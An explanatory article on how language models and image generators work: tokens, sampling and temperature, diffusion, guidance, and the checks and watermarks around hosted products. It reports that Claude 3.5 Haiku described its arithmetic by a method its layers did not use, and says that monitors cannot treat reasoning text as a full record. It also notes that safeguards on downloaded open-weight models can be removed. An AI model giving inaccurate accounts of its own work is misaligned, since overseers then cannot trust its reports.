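# How generative models make text and images from prompts, and what this means for misuse and oversight

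## What happens between a prompt and a result?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images or other data of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney are built around one or more of these models. The user enters a prompt, such as a question or a short description of a picture, and the model computes a result rather than searching a library of finished works. Anyone who wants to prevent a certain kind of output therefore has to change the model or control what goes into it and what comes out, since there is no catalogue from which to remove that output.

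Image generation became a mass product within six years, as the releases of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrate. OpenAI presented its first image generator in *DALL·E* (2021) in January 2021. DALL-E 2 went to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022 and opened to everyone that September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). By November people were making over 4 million images a day with it, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). DALL-E 3 followed in 2023. In early 2025 a new image model arrived in ChatGPT and quickly went viral, as Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* (2026) recounts. Images 2.0 came out in April 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the day DALL-E 2 and 3 would stop working for outside developers, and the last DALL-E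 option inside ChatGPT was due to end on 30 August, according to Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026). Images 2.5 followed in September, when users were making more than 3 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Images 2.6 came out on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week, roughly 140 times the rate of late 2022. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no newer image model up to 30 November.

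### Weights, training and generation

Today's generative models are neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple, connected calculating units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the model produces. Training sets these weights automatically, and the first DALL-E had about 12 billion of them.

A language model is a generative model that writes text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates its training with the opening "So long and thanks for". From these words the network computes a probability for every word that could come next. The simplified example has only four candidates: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word in the training text is "all", so the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to "all", which is about 0.82. If the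 text had continued with "that", the penalty would have been about 2.5. The program then changes all the weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next word.

The expense comes from repeating this process. In its main round of training, a model goes through billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments commissioned from independent experts. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Developers then train the model further in shorter rounds, using instructions paired with good responses and pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one.

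Generation, the computation that answers a request, uses the model's weights but doesn't change them. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives short recipes for training one common type of image model and for generating images with it. The training recipe begins by picking a picture from the training data and ends by updating the weights. The generation recipe begins with random noise, runs the network a fixed number of times and returns an image. It uses no training pictures, so they can affect the result only through the weights.

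Generating a single image is also fast and cheap. The faster version of Images 2.6 can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gave typical prices of 4 to 35 cents per image for Images 2.0. The large expense therefore comes before release, and each additional picture costs almost nothing by comparison, whatever it depicts.

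Developers keep fine-tuning their models after release, though, by training them further on smaller sets of examples, and they also bring out successors. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt does not change the weights of the model that answers it, but developers may still use the prompt to train a later model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's safety report on the product, lists information that users provide or generate among the training data for Images 2.5.

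### One draw from many possible results

The four candidates for the next word and their probabilities form a probability distribution, which lists every word that could come next and its share of the total probability. The program picks a word from the list at random, in proportion to these shares. In a hundred draws, it would pick "all" about 44 times and "that" about eight. A language model writes a whole text by repeating such draws, each time taking into account the words it has already produced.

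The same idea applies to complete results. If *c* stands for the prompt and *x* for a possible result, the model represents a distribution *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of each *x* given *c*. Many results can fit the same prompt. OpenAI wrote of the first DALL-E that a caption corresponds to "an infinitude of plausible images". Its example was a painting of a capybara in a field at sunrise. Depending on where the animal is, the painting may need a shadow that the caption doesn't mention. "A fox reading a newspaper", the request that the rest of this section follows, leaves even more open. The fox may sit in an armchair or stand on a railway platform, and the picture may be a watercolour or look like a photograph. Chance decides much of this, so the same prompt can produce a different fox the next time.

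No computer could store such a distribution as a list. The first DALL-E coded a picture as 1,024 tokens, the units a model reads or writes, which here were coded pieces of an image. Each token had 8,192 possible values. That allows 8,192 to the power of 1,024 different pictures, a number with more than 4,000 digits, while the model contained about 12 billion numbers. Nearly all of these pictures would look like static, or like something other than a fox, and have almost no probability. The weights hold what the program needs to produce the others. A language model does this by computing explicit probabilities for one token after another. Many image generators instead turn random noise into a picture step by step and never output a probability for the whole picture.

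A generative model learns its distribution from examples. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) gives the standard definition of the task, which is to produce new samples that follow the same unknown distribution as the examples. The results should therefore vary as the examples vary. This aim is demanding, and it covers unwanted patterns as well as useful ones. Jurafsky and Martin mention the unfinished sentence "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors only with male pronouns, and its output will repeat that bias.

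That definition includes neither truth nor harmfulness. They affect the odds of an output only as far as the choice of training examples, or later training on people's ratings, has built them in. A forged newspaper front page can therefore be a very good sample, which is one reason companies surround the model with other programs.

### The route of one request

Suppose a user types "a fox reading a newspaper" into ChatGPT. The system card for Images 2.5 describes most of the process such a request goes through, which has six stages.

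1. Hidden instructions. The product adds text of its own, which the user normally does not see. In a chatbot this text is the system prompt, and it can be long: the one for Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, ran to 1,700 words. For image requests OpenAI also uses special safety prompts. "Prompt" in the full sense therefore means everything that the model receives before it generates, including earlier conversation and uploaded pictures, and the user's five words may be a small part of it.
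2. A check of the prompt. Software compares the request with the company's rules and can stop it there. OpenAI does this twice, before the request goes to the image model and again when it reaches the image system. A fox with a newspaper should pass.
3. The model. This is where the draw takes place and the picture comes into being.
4. A check of the output. Software examines the finished picture, which may contain things that the prompt never mentioned. The newspaper needs a front page, for instance, and the model might fill it with a recognisable politician.
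5. A mark of origin. OpenAI attaches signed information about how the file came about, following an industry standard named C2PA, and embeds an invisible pattern with SynthID, a tool from Google's laboratory DeepMind.
6. Delivery. The picture appears in the chat, and from then on the user can save it, crop it or post it anywhere.

This order is slightly simplified, because the system card does not specify whether marking comes before or after the last check. Requests in the "thinking" mode that came with Images 2.0 also involve extra steps. Before generating the image, the system plans the composition and can search the web for new information to add to the prompt.

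Outsiders know least about the model itself. The Next Web reported that OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 removes noise, produces tokens one after another, or combines the two methods. General accounts of how image generators work are based on published research and on models that outsiders can inspect, so they may not fit this product in every detail.

### The model, the product and the computer it runs on

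Only one of the six stops is the generative model, and the rest belong to the product around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. For images, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst is a model and ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a product.

In everyday speech, people treat the two as the same thing, which causes confusion about misuse. "ChatGPT refused to draw it" may mean that the chat model turned the request down because of its training or hidden instructions. It may also mean that a separate check stopped the request, or that the image model made the picture and another check withheld it. The user gets no picture in any of these cases, but fixing a mistake could require retraining a model, rewriting its instructions or adjusting a check, depending on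 what blocked the picture.

Many products can also use the same model. Developers can build a design tool or a shop's website that sends requests to OpenAI's image models through an interface called an API. The outside company writes its own instructions and may add its own checks. Some of OpenAI's safeguards still apply because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls. For example, images made through the API also contain the SynthID pattern.

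Such a model is hosted, meaning that the prompt travels to the company's machines and only the result comes back. This gives the company a good deal of control over how people use the model. It can keep records, suspend an account, change a check overnight, or withdraw the model altogether. OpenAI has scheduled GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0, for shutdown on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after its release.

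An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Training it may have taken a data centre, but many such models run on a good home computer, where the request for a fox never leaves the machine. The downloaded weights supply only the model, so hidden instructions, checks and marks of origin exist only if the program that runs the weights includes them, and whoever controls the computer can usually remove them. OpenAI could end everyone's access to DALL-E 3 by switching it off, but a developer can't recall downloaded weights, and the model keeps working as long as someone has a copy.

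## How does a language model write a text that did not exist before?

Nearly all language models write by autoregressive generation, which produces text one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text so far, draws a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for a story about the fox with the newspaper and the model has written "The fox folded the", it computes the next probabilities from the user's request and those four words.

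### From the text to a list of scores

The program first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while the program splits rarer words into several. DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

Words can be split into tokens at odd places. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered "2" or "3" every time. The right answer is one, but the model doesn't receive the spelling inside a token.

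The program then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a table among the model's weights. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons process the information at each position separately (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

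In an attention layer, the model computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a mixture of their contents, in those proportions, to the vector for the current position. In "The fox folded the", the vector for the last word starts out representing little more than a common article. After many layers, it can also include information about the fox, the folding and the newspaper in the user's request, all of which the model needs to make a good guess at the next word. The model then uses this final vector to compute one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

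### From the scores to one token

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose there are only four possible tokens: "paper" with a score of 3, "newspaper" with 2, "page" with 1 and "corner" with 0. The powers are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 31.2, so "paper" has a probability of 20.1 / 31.2, or 0.64. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a token that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.72 times as likely.

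Developers can set the program to always take the most likely token, but Jurafsky and Martin report that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. The same prompt also produces the same text every time. Drawing tokens strictly by their probabilities can instead produce nonsense. A vocabulary holds many tokens that make no sense at a given point, and their tiny probabilities add up. If they total 2 percent at each step, a text of 50 tokens has only a 36 percent chance of avoiding them all.

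Temperature is the most common remedy. The program divides every score by a number τ before applying softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / τ) / [exp(*s*₁ / τ) + exp(*s*₂ / τ) + …]

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows them.

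| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paper | 3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| newspaper | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| page | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| corner | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the fox folds a corner in about one of every 500 draws, and at 2, in about one of every ten. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely, which produces gibberish.

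Top-p sampling cuts off the unlikely tokens instead. The program sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.9 and temperature 1, "paper" and "newspaper" together reach only 0.88, so the program also keeps "page", which brings the total to 0.97. It drops "corner" and rescales the remaining three probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The length of the list depends on how the probability is spread across the tokens. At temperature 0.5 the top two tokens already total 0.98, so the program keeps only those, whereas at temperature 2 the top three total slightly less than 0.9, so it keeps all four.

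All these settings are part of the program that runs the model. Developers can also bias the draw so that the text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern.

### One token after another

If the model draws "paper", it next computes what could follow "The fox folded the paper". A noun was plausible in the previous round, but a second one now has almost no chance. The vocabulary also includes a stop token, which marks the end of a text and gets a score in every round like any other token. The loop ends when the model draws the stop token or the text reaches a limit the developer set, so the length of the story depends partly on chance.

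Multiplying the probabilities of the individual draws gives the probability of the whole text. For a prompt *c* and a text of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = *p*(*x*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of each word's probability given all the words before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any distribution over texts. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is added. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

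The same multiplication explains where new texts come from. If a model has just three plausible tokens to choose from at each of 50 steps, enough for two or three short sentences, it can produce 3 to the power of 50 different texts, or about 7 × 10²³. Even trillions of training passages could contain less than a billionth of these, so most of what the model writes at this length is new. The exception is when it has learned a passage so thoroughly that one token dominates at every step, and it reproduces that passage.

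Training works on the same factors. The penalty for a single word, the negative logarithm of its probability, becomes an average over all positions in a training text:

loss = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

The bracket equals the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss makes entire training texts more probable, even though the program handles them word by word. During training, the program always supplies the real text up to each position, however badly the model predicted it. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. When the model writes for a user, it instead builds on the words it has already produced, which may include mistakes.

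### What further training changes

A model that has only learned to continue text may well follow a question with another question instead of answering it, because the web contains many lists of questions. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on instructions and good responses, using the same loss as before. This makes the model more likely to choose tokens that begin an answer than tokens that begin another question. The loop that generates text token by token doesn't change.

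Training on preferences shifts the probabilities again. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money. One continuation calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the other suggests starting with fake expense reports. Training raises the probability of the continuation that people accepted and lowers the probability of the one they rejected. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this step. The model writes complete answers with its usual loop, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the answers that scored well. The scores can come from a model that predicts human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

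In the fox story, if further training raises the score of "corner" from 0 to 3 and leaves the other scores alone, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 0.03 to 0.40. The probability of "paper" falls from 0.64 to 0.40, and the other two probabilities also fall, because all four must add up to one. Training can also lower a token's score and make it extremely unlikely, but it can't remove the token from the list, because a power of *e* is never zero. A refusal, like any other output, is a text that training has made probable after certain prompts.

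These shifts can also affect how well the model's probabilities match reality. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

### Reasoning text

Many current models write out a long piece of working before they answer. Products label it "thinking" or "reasoning" and often hide it from the user, but the model produces it in the same loop as the answer. The working can improve the answer because each token becomes part of the input for every later token. The layers perform a fixed amount of computation per token, but a model that has written down an intermediate result can use it later instead of doing the whole task in one pass.

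DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, spelled out the word DEEPSEEK letter by letter in its working and correctly counted one D. Spelling the word out made each letter a separate token, so the model could work with the letters individually.

The effect of reasoning varies a good deal between tasks. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 80.0 to 88.3 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 51 to 76 in a simulation of airline customer service. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, the score was 82.6 with and without reasoning. Reasoning also made the output about four times as long, raising the average over seven tests from 1,816 tokens to 7,207.

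A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match the computation in its layers. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model wrote this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't rule out that reasoning written before an answer influences it. But it does mean that people who monitor reasoning text for signs of trouble can't treat it as a full record of the computation.

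### Does predicting the next token rule out planning?

The loop doesn't rule out that a language model plans ahead. It determines only the order in which tokens come out, not what the layers compute before each one. The chain rule applies to carefully planned texts as well as improvised ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

Training rewards looking ahead. A researcher who worked on the Anthropic study, quoted in the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, gives a small example. Claude answers "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To write "An" rather than "A", the model needs some information about the next word.

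Lindsey and colleagues looked for longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it complete rhyming couplets. One opening line mentioned a carrot and ended in "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced this line, the researchers built a replacement model, an imitation of the original with 30 million components, or features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

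To test whether those features affected the outcome, the researchers also intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line so that it led up to "habit". In another test, they weakened "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened "green", which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. The words leading up to it usually made sense. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The plan needs no separate storage because the line break remains part of the text, and the attention layers can use its vectors in each later round.

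This evidence has clear limits. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they don't know whether the model improvised the rest or their tool missed the plan. Their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. The replacement model also imitates the original imperfectly. The evidence doesn't show how often language models plan, or whether they do so over more than a line of verse. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction rules out planning, and the interventions provide one, because they changed what the original model wrote.

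### Why the loop produces fluent falsehoods

No step in the loop checks whether a sentence is true. A wrong date passes through the same layers and the same draw as a correct one, and the prose is equally good. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

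Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the aim of training, which is to match the distribution of the training texts. A model easily learns that a sentence about a birthday ends in a date, and it also learns Einstein's date because many texts repeat it. But most people's birthdays follow no pattern and appear once or never, so the model can learn the form of the sentence but not the fact. For such cases, they derive a minimum error rate. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only its first round of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. This works because the number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

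The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues test this judge on an even mixture of valid statements and errors. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when judging, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Where there is no pattern to learn, the judge is wrong almost half the time, so nearly everything the model writes about such facts will be false.

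This result would hold for any way of generating text that fits the same distribution, not only for predicting one word after another. A model could still avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know". Further training could teach a model to give that answer only when it lacks the fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the average score only when the model has more than a 90 percent chance of being right. This part of their case rests on an analysis of scoring rules, so it is less secure than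 the mathematics of the first round of training.

The loop also means that the model can correct a token only by writing more text after it. In an example from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, Gemma 4, with reasoning switched off, had to solve a short arithmetic problem and give the answer first. It answered −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions where they often gave a wrong answer and then, instead of correcting it, justified it with further false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of these mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. Writing the working before the answer reduces this risk. Lowering the temperature doesn't, because when the most likely token is wrong, the model will then choose it more often.

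### Language models that use diffusion

A few language models start from random noise and revise many tokens at once, a method called diffusion. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) presented one such model, DiffusionGemma, in *DiffusionGemma* on 10 June 2026. It fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and revises the whole block about 12 times on average before moving on to the next. On the arithmetic problem that Gemma 4 got wrong, it also started with −1 but replaced it with −25 before the text was finished. The main attraction of diffusion is speed. On the same type of chip, DiffusionGemma writes nearly 1,500 tokens a second and Gemma 4 about 300, although Gemma 4 scores 88.3 on AIME 2026 and DiffusionGemma only 69.1. Inception followed in October with Mercury 3, which writes 1,068 tokens a second and matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Inception's *Diffusion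 at Scale*. Those two are fast, cheap models, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer stronger ones. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that current diffusion designs need 3 to 7.8 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well, depending on the size of the blocks. Hybrids may turn out to be a better compromise. Uno, described by Liu (2026) in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, keeps the probabilities of an autoregressive model and uses diffusion only to draw several tokens at once. It runs up to three times as fast as the model it builds on, and a version with 8 billion weights beat DiffusionGemma on every test of tool use, programming and long texts. For now, language models are still "by and large" autoregressive, as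 Dieleman (2026) wrote in August in *Continuous diffusion language models*.

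## How does an image generator turn a sentence into a picture?

Image generators use the same two methods as language models but rely much more on diffusion. Pictures also contain far more data than the prompts that describe them. The request for a fox reading a newspaper is only a handful of tokens, while even a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 brightness values, three for each pixel. The generator has to choose all of these values so that they fit both the request and one another.

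### Adding noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns from pictures that the training program has deliberately spoiled with random noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this can lead to high-quality results. They rescale every brightness value from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1, then mix it with noise:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ × *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) × *e*

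Here *x*₀ is the original value and *x*ₜ is the noisy value at step *t*. The noise *e* is a random number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, usually between −2 and 2. The share of signal left, *a*ₜ, is 1 for an untouched picture and close to 0 for pure noise.

Suppose a pixel on the fox's newspaper has a bright value of 0.8, or about 230 on the usual scale. If *a*ₜ is 0.25 and *e* is −1, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−1), or about −0.47, which is fairly dark. If the pixel next to it was equally bright but its noise is 0.5, it ends up at 0.83. Across the whole picture, such differences look like the static on an old television. The square roots keep the spread of the values roughly constant, so the picture turns into static without becoming brighter or dimmer overall.

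Ho and colleagues use 1,000 noise levels. The share of signal falls from 0.9999 at the first step to 0.25 at about step 370 and 0.00004 at the last. With the formula, the program can jump directly to any of these levels, so it can reach step 370 without adding noise hundreds of times.

In each round of training, the program picks a picture, a step and some noise. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise in every value. The penalty is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction, averaged over the picture. If the network predicts −0.9 for the newspaper pixel instead of −1, the squared difference for that pixel is 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights slightly, as in training a language model. Nobody has to label the noise by hand, because the program keeps a record of the noise it added.

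The network cannot separate the noise from the picture using one pixel alone, because a value of −0.47 could come from a bright pixel with strong negative noise or a dark one with hardly any. It has to use the surrounding pixels as well. Newspapers have straight edges and even surfaces, whereas the noise in one pixel is unrelated to the noise in the next. To use this difference, the network needs information about how pictures usually look, which training must build into its weights.

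### Removing the noise in steps

Because the formula can be reversed, a prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the picture. Subtracting the noise from −0.47 and dividing by 0.5 gives the original 0.8. If the network predicts −0.9 instead of −1, the recovered value is 0.63. The same mistake has a much larger effect when less signal is left. At a signal share of 0.01, it would shift the pixel by about 1, which is half the range.

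A picture that is almost pure static could have come from a huge number of originals, and the squared penalty makes their average the best answer. The average of many pictures of foxes in different places is a brownish smear, so going from static to a picture in a single step would produce something similar.

The program therefore works in steps. At each step, it estimates the finished picture, mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before and runs the network again on the result. If the network's predictions for the newspaper pixel were perfect and the program raised the share of signal from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.9 and finally 1, the pixel's value would go from −0.47 to −0.14, 0.44 and 0.80. In real generation no original exists, and the estimate changes as the shapes become clearer. Large shapes such as the outline of the fox settle first, and fine details such as fur and newsprint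 settle last.

The starting noise can determine which picture the program produces. Suppose the training data consists of one-pixel pictures, half of them bright, at 0.8, and half dark, at −0.8. The program starts with a random value of 0.5, which is almost pure noise. With 1 percent of the signal left, the best estimate of the original is 0.03, only slightly toward bright. The program mixes that estimate into the next step, which makes the next estimate slightly brighter. With less noise, the same value of 0.5 would give a best estimate of 0.41 at half the signal and 0.80 at 90 percent. The run ends at the bright picture, while a start at −0.5 ends at the dark one.

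In a full-size picture, many thousands of values tip together in this way, and their combination determines whether the fox sits in an armchair or stands on a railway platform. With millions of varied training pictures, the result is usually a new combination rather than a copy of one example. Ho and colleagues also add a little fresh noise after every step except the last, which introduces more randomness. Other versions of the loop leave this out, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness. Many programs derive all their random numbers from one number, the seed, so a user who enters the same seed, prompt and settings again usually gets the same picture.

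Running the network 1,000 times for one picture is slow, and later versions need far fewer steps. Flow matching, which *Out of the Black Forest* describes as a form of diffusion, takes a weighted average of picture and noise. Halfway between its picture value of 0.8 and a noise value of −1, the newspaper pixel has a value of −0.1. The network learns to predict the whole difference between noise and picture, here −1.8. Subtracting half of that difference from −0.1 gives the original 0.8. The German company Black Forest Labs uses this method for its FLUX generators. According to the company's *FLUX 3* (2026), its current family produces pictures, video and sound from one flow matching model.

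### Working on a compressed picture

Even with fewer steps, a network that processes every pixel at each step needs a great deal of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest diffusion models of the time would have taken 150 to 1,000 days to train on a single graphics processor. Much of this computation went into fine detail that people hardly notice.

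Latent diffusion models run diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent image. Developers first train an encoder, which shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the grid back into a picture. With eightfold compression in each direction, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, so the diffusion model handles 4,096 positions instead of 262,144. Each position holds a few numbers that summarise the corresponding patch of the picture. During generation, the program starts with random numbers on the small grid and removes noise there, then runs the decoder only once.

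The degree of compression is a trade-off between training speed and image quality. Rombach and colleagues compared otherwise similar models trained for the same number of steps. With no compression or only twofold compression, training progressed slowly. At 32-fold compression, so much information was missing that quality soon stopped improving. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. The researchers also warn that the decoder can limit quality when an image needs pixel-level accuracy, because it can't restore what the encoder has discarded. Small print on the fox's newspaper is an example.

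The saving helped move image generation onto home computers. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight generator of 2022, grew out of this work. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 5.6 billion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up about 5.6 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on many home graphics cards. One version was trained further so that it needs fewer steps.

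### How the words reach the picture

To add the prompt to this loop, developers use a text encoder, a network that turns the words into vectors much as the layers of a language model do.

The image network then uses these vectors through cross-attention. It works like the attention in a language model, except that each position in the picture draws on the words of the prompt. The calculation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) × *V*

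The network computes *Q*, the queries, from the current noisy picture, and *K* and *V*, the keys and values, from the words. Comparing a position's query with a word's key gives a score for how relevant the word is to that position. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns the scores into shares, as it turns a language model's scores into probabilities.

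Suppose that at a position where the fox's head is forming, "fox" scores 2, "newspaper" 1 and "reading" 0. These scores become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position receives the three words' values mixed in those proportions, and the network uses the mixture when it predicts the noise. A position lower down, where the paper is taking shape, can have different shares. Cross-attention runs at several points in the network at each step, so the words influence the picture from the first rough shapes to the last details.

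Rombach and colleagues trained a text-to-image model of this kind, with 1.45 billion weights, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They also used cross-attention to control where each object goes in a picture, using a set of labelled boxes called a layout. Cross-attention works with anything that an encoder can turn into vectors, including another picture.

### Guidance

A model used just as it was trained often follows the prompt too loosely. Asked for a fox with a newspaper, for instance, it may draw only the fox. Nearly every diffusion generator of the early 2020s therefore exaggerated the prompt's effect, using a method from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022).

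During training, the program occasionally replaces the caption with an empty one. The same network thus learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the program runs it both ways and combines the results. In the notation of *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), with *s* for the strength of guidance, the formula amounts to

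guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *s* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

If the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a strength of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3, or 2.45. At strength 0 the program would ignore the prompt, and at strength 1 it would use the ordinary prediction of 0.5. Higher strengths move the prediction in the same direction but well past that point. (Ho and Salimans count from the prediction with the prompt, so their setting for the same result is 6.5.)

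The difference between the two predictions shows what the prompt changes, so multiplying it strengthens the prompt's effect. The program produces a picture *x* with probability roughly proportional to *p*(*x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)ˢ. The factor *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of the prompt *c* given the picture, and raising it to a power favours pictures from which someone could easily guess the prompt. A fox in plain view is therefore more likely to appear than one half hidden behind a newspaper. Ho and Salimans stress that this is only an approximation, because a real network's two predictions need not correspond exactly to any such probability.

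Stronger guidance reduces variety, much as a low temperature does in a language model. Rombach and colleagues measured this effect on a model that draws objects from a fixed list of categories. With a guidance strength of just 1.5, precision, which measures how realistic the pictures are, rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real photographs the model covers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. *Generative Models* (2026) also describes guidance as trading diversity for a closer match to the prompt. More direct ways of imitating a low temperature don't work well. Ho and Salimans note that reducing the random noise during generation produces blurry pictures.

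### Pictures as tokens

Autoregressive image generators treat a picture as a kind of text and don't use noise. An encoder divides the picture into patches and replaces each with a token, which is the number of the best match in a fixed list called a codebook. This list serves as the vocabulary for pictures. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. Each token must refer to an entry in the codebook, whereas a latent image in a diffusion model can hold any numbers.

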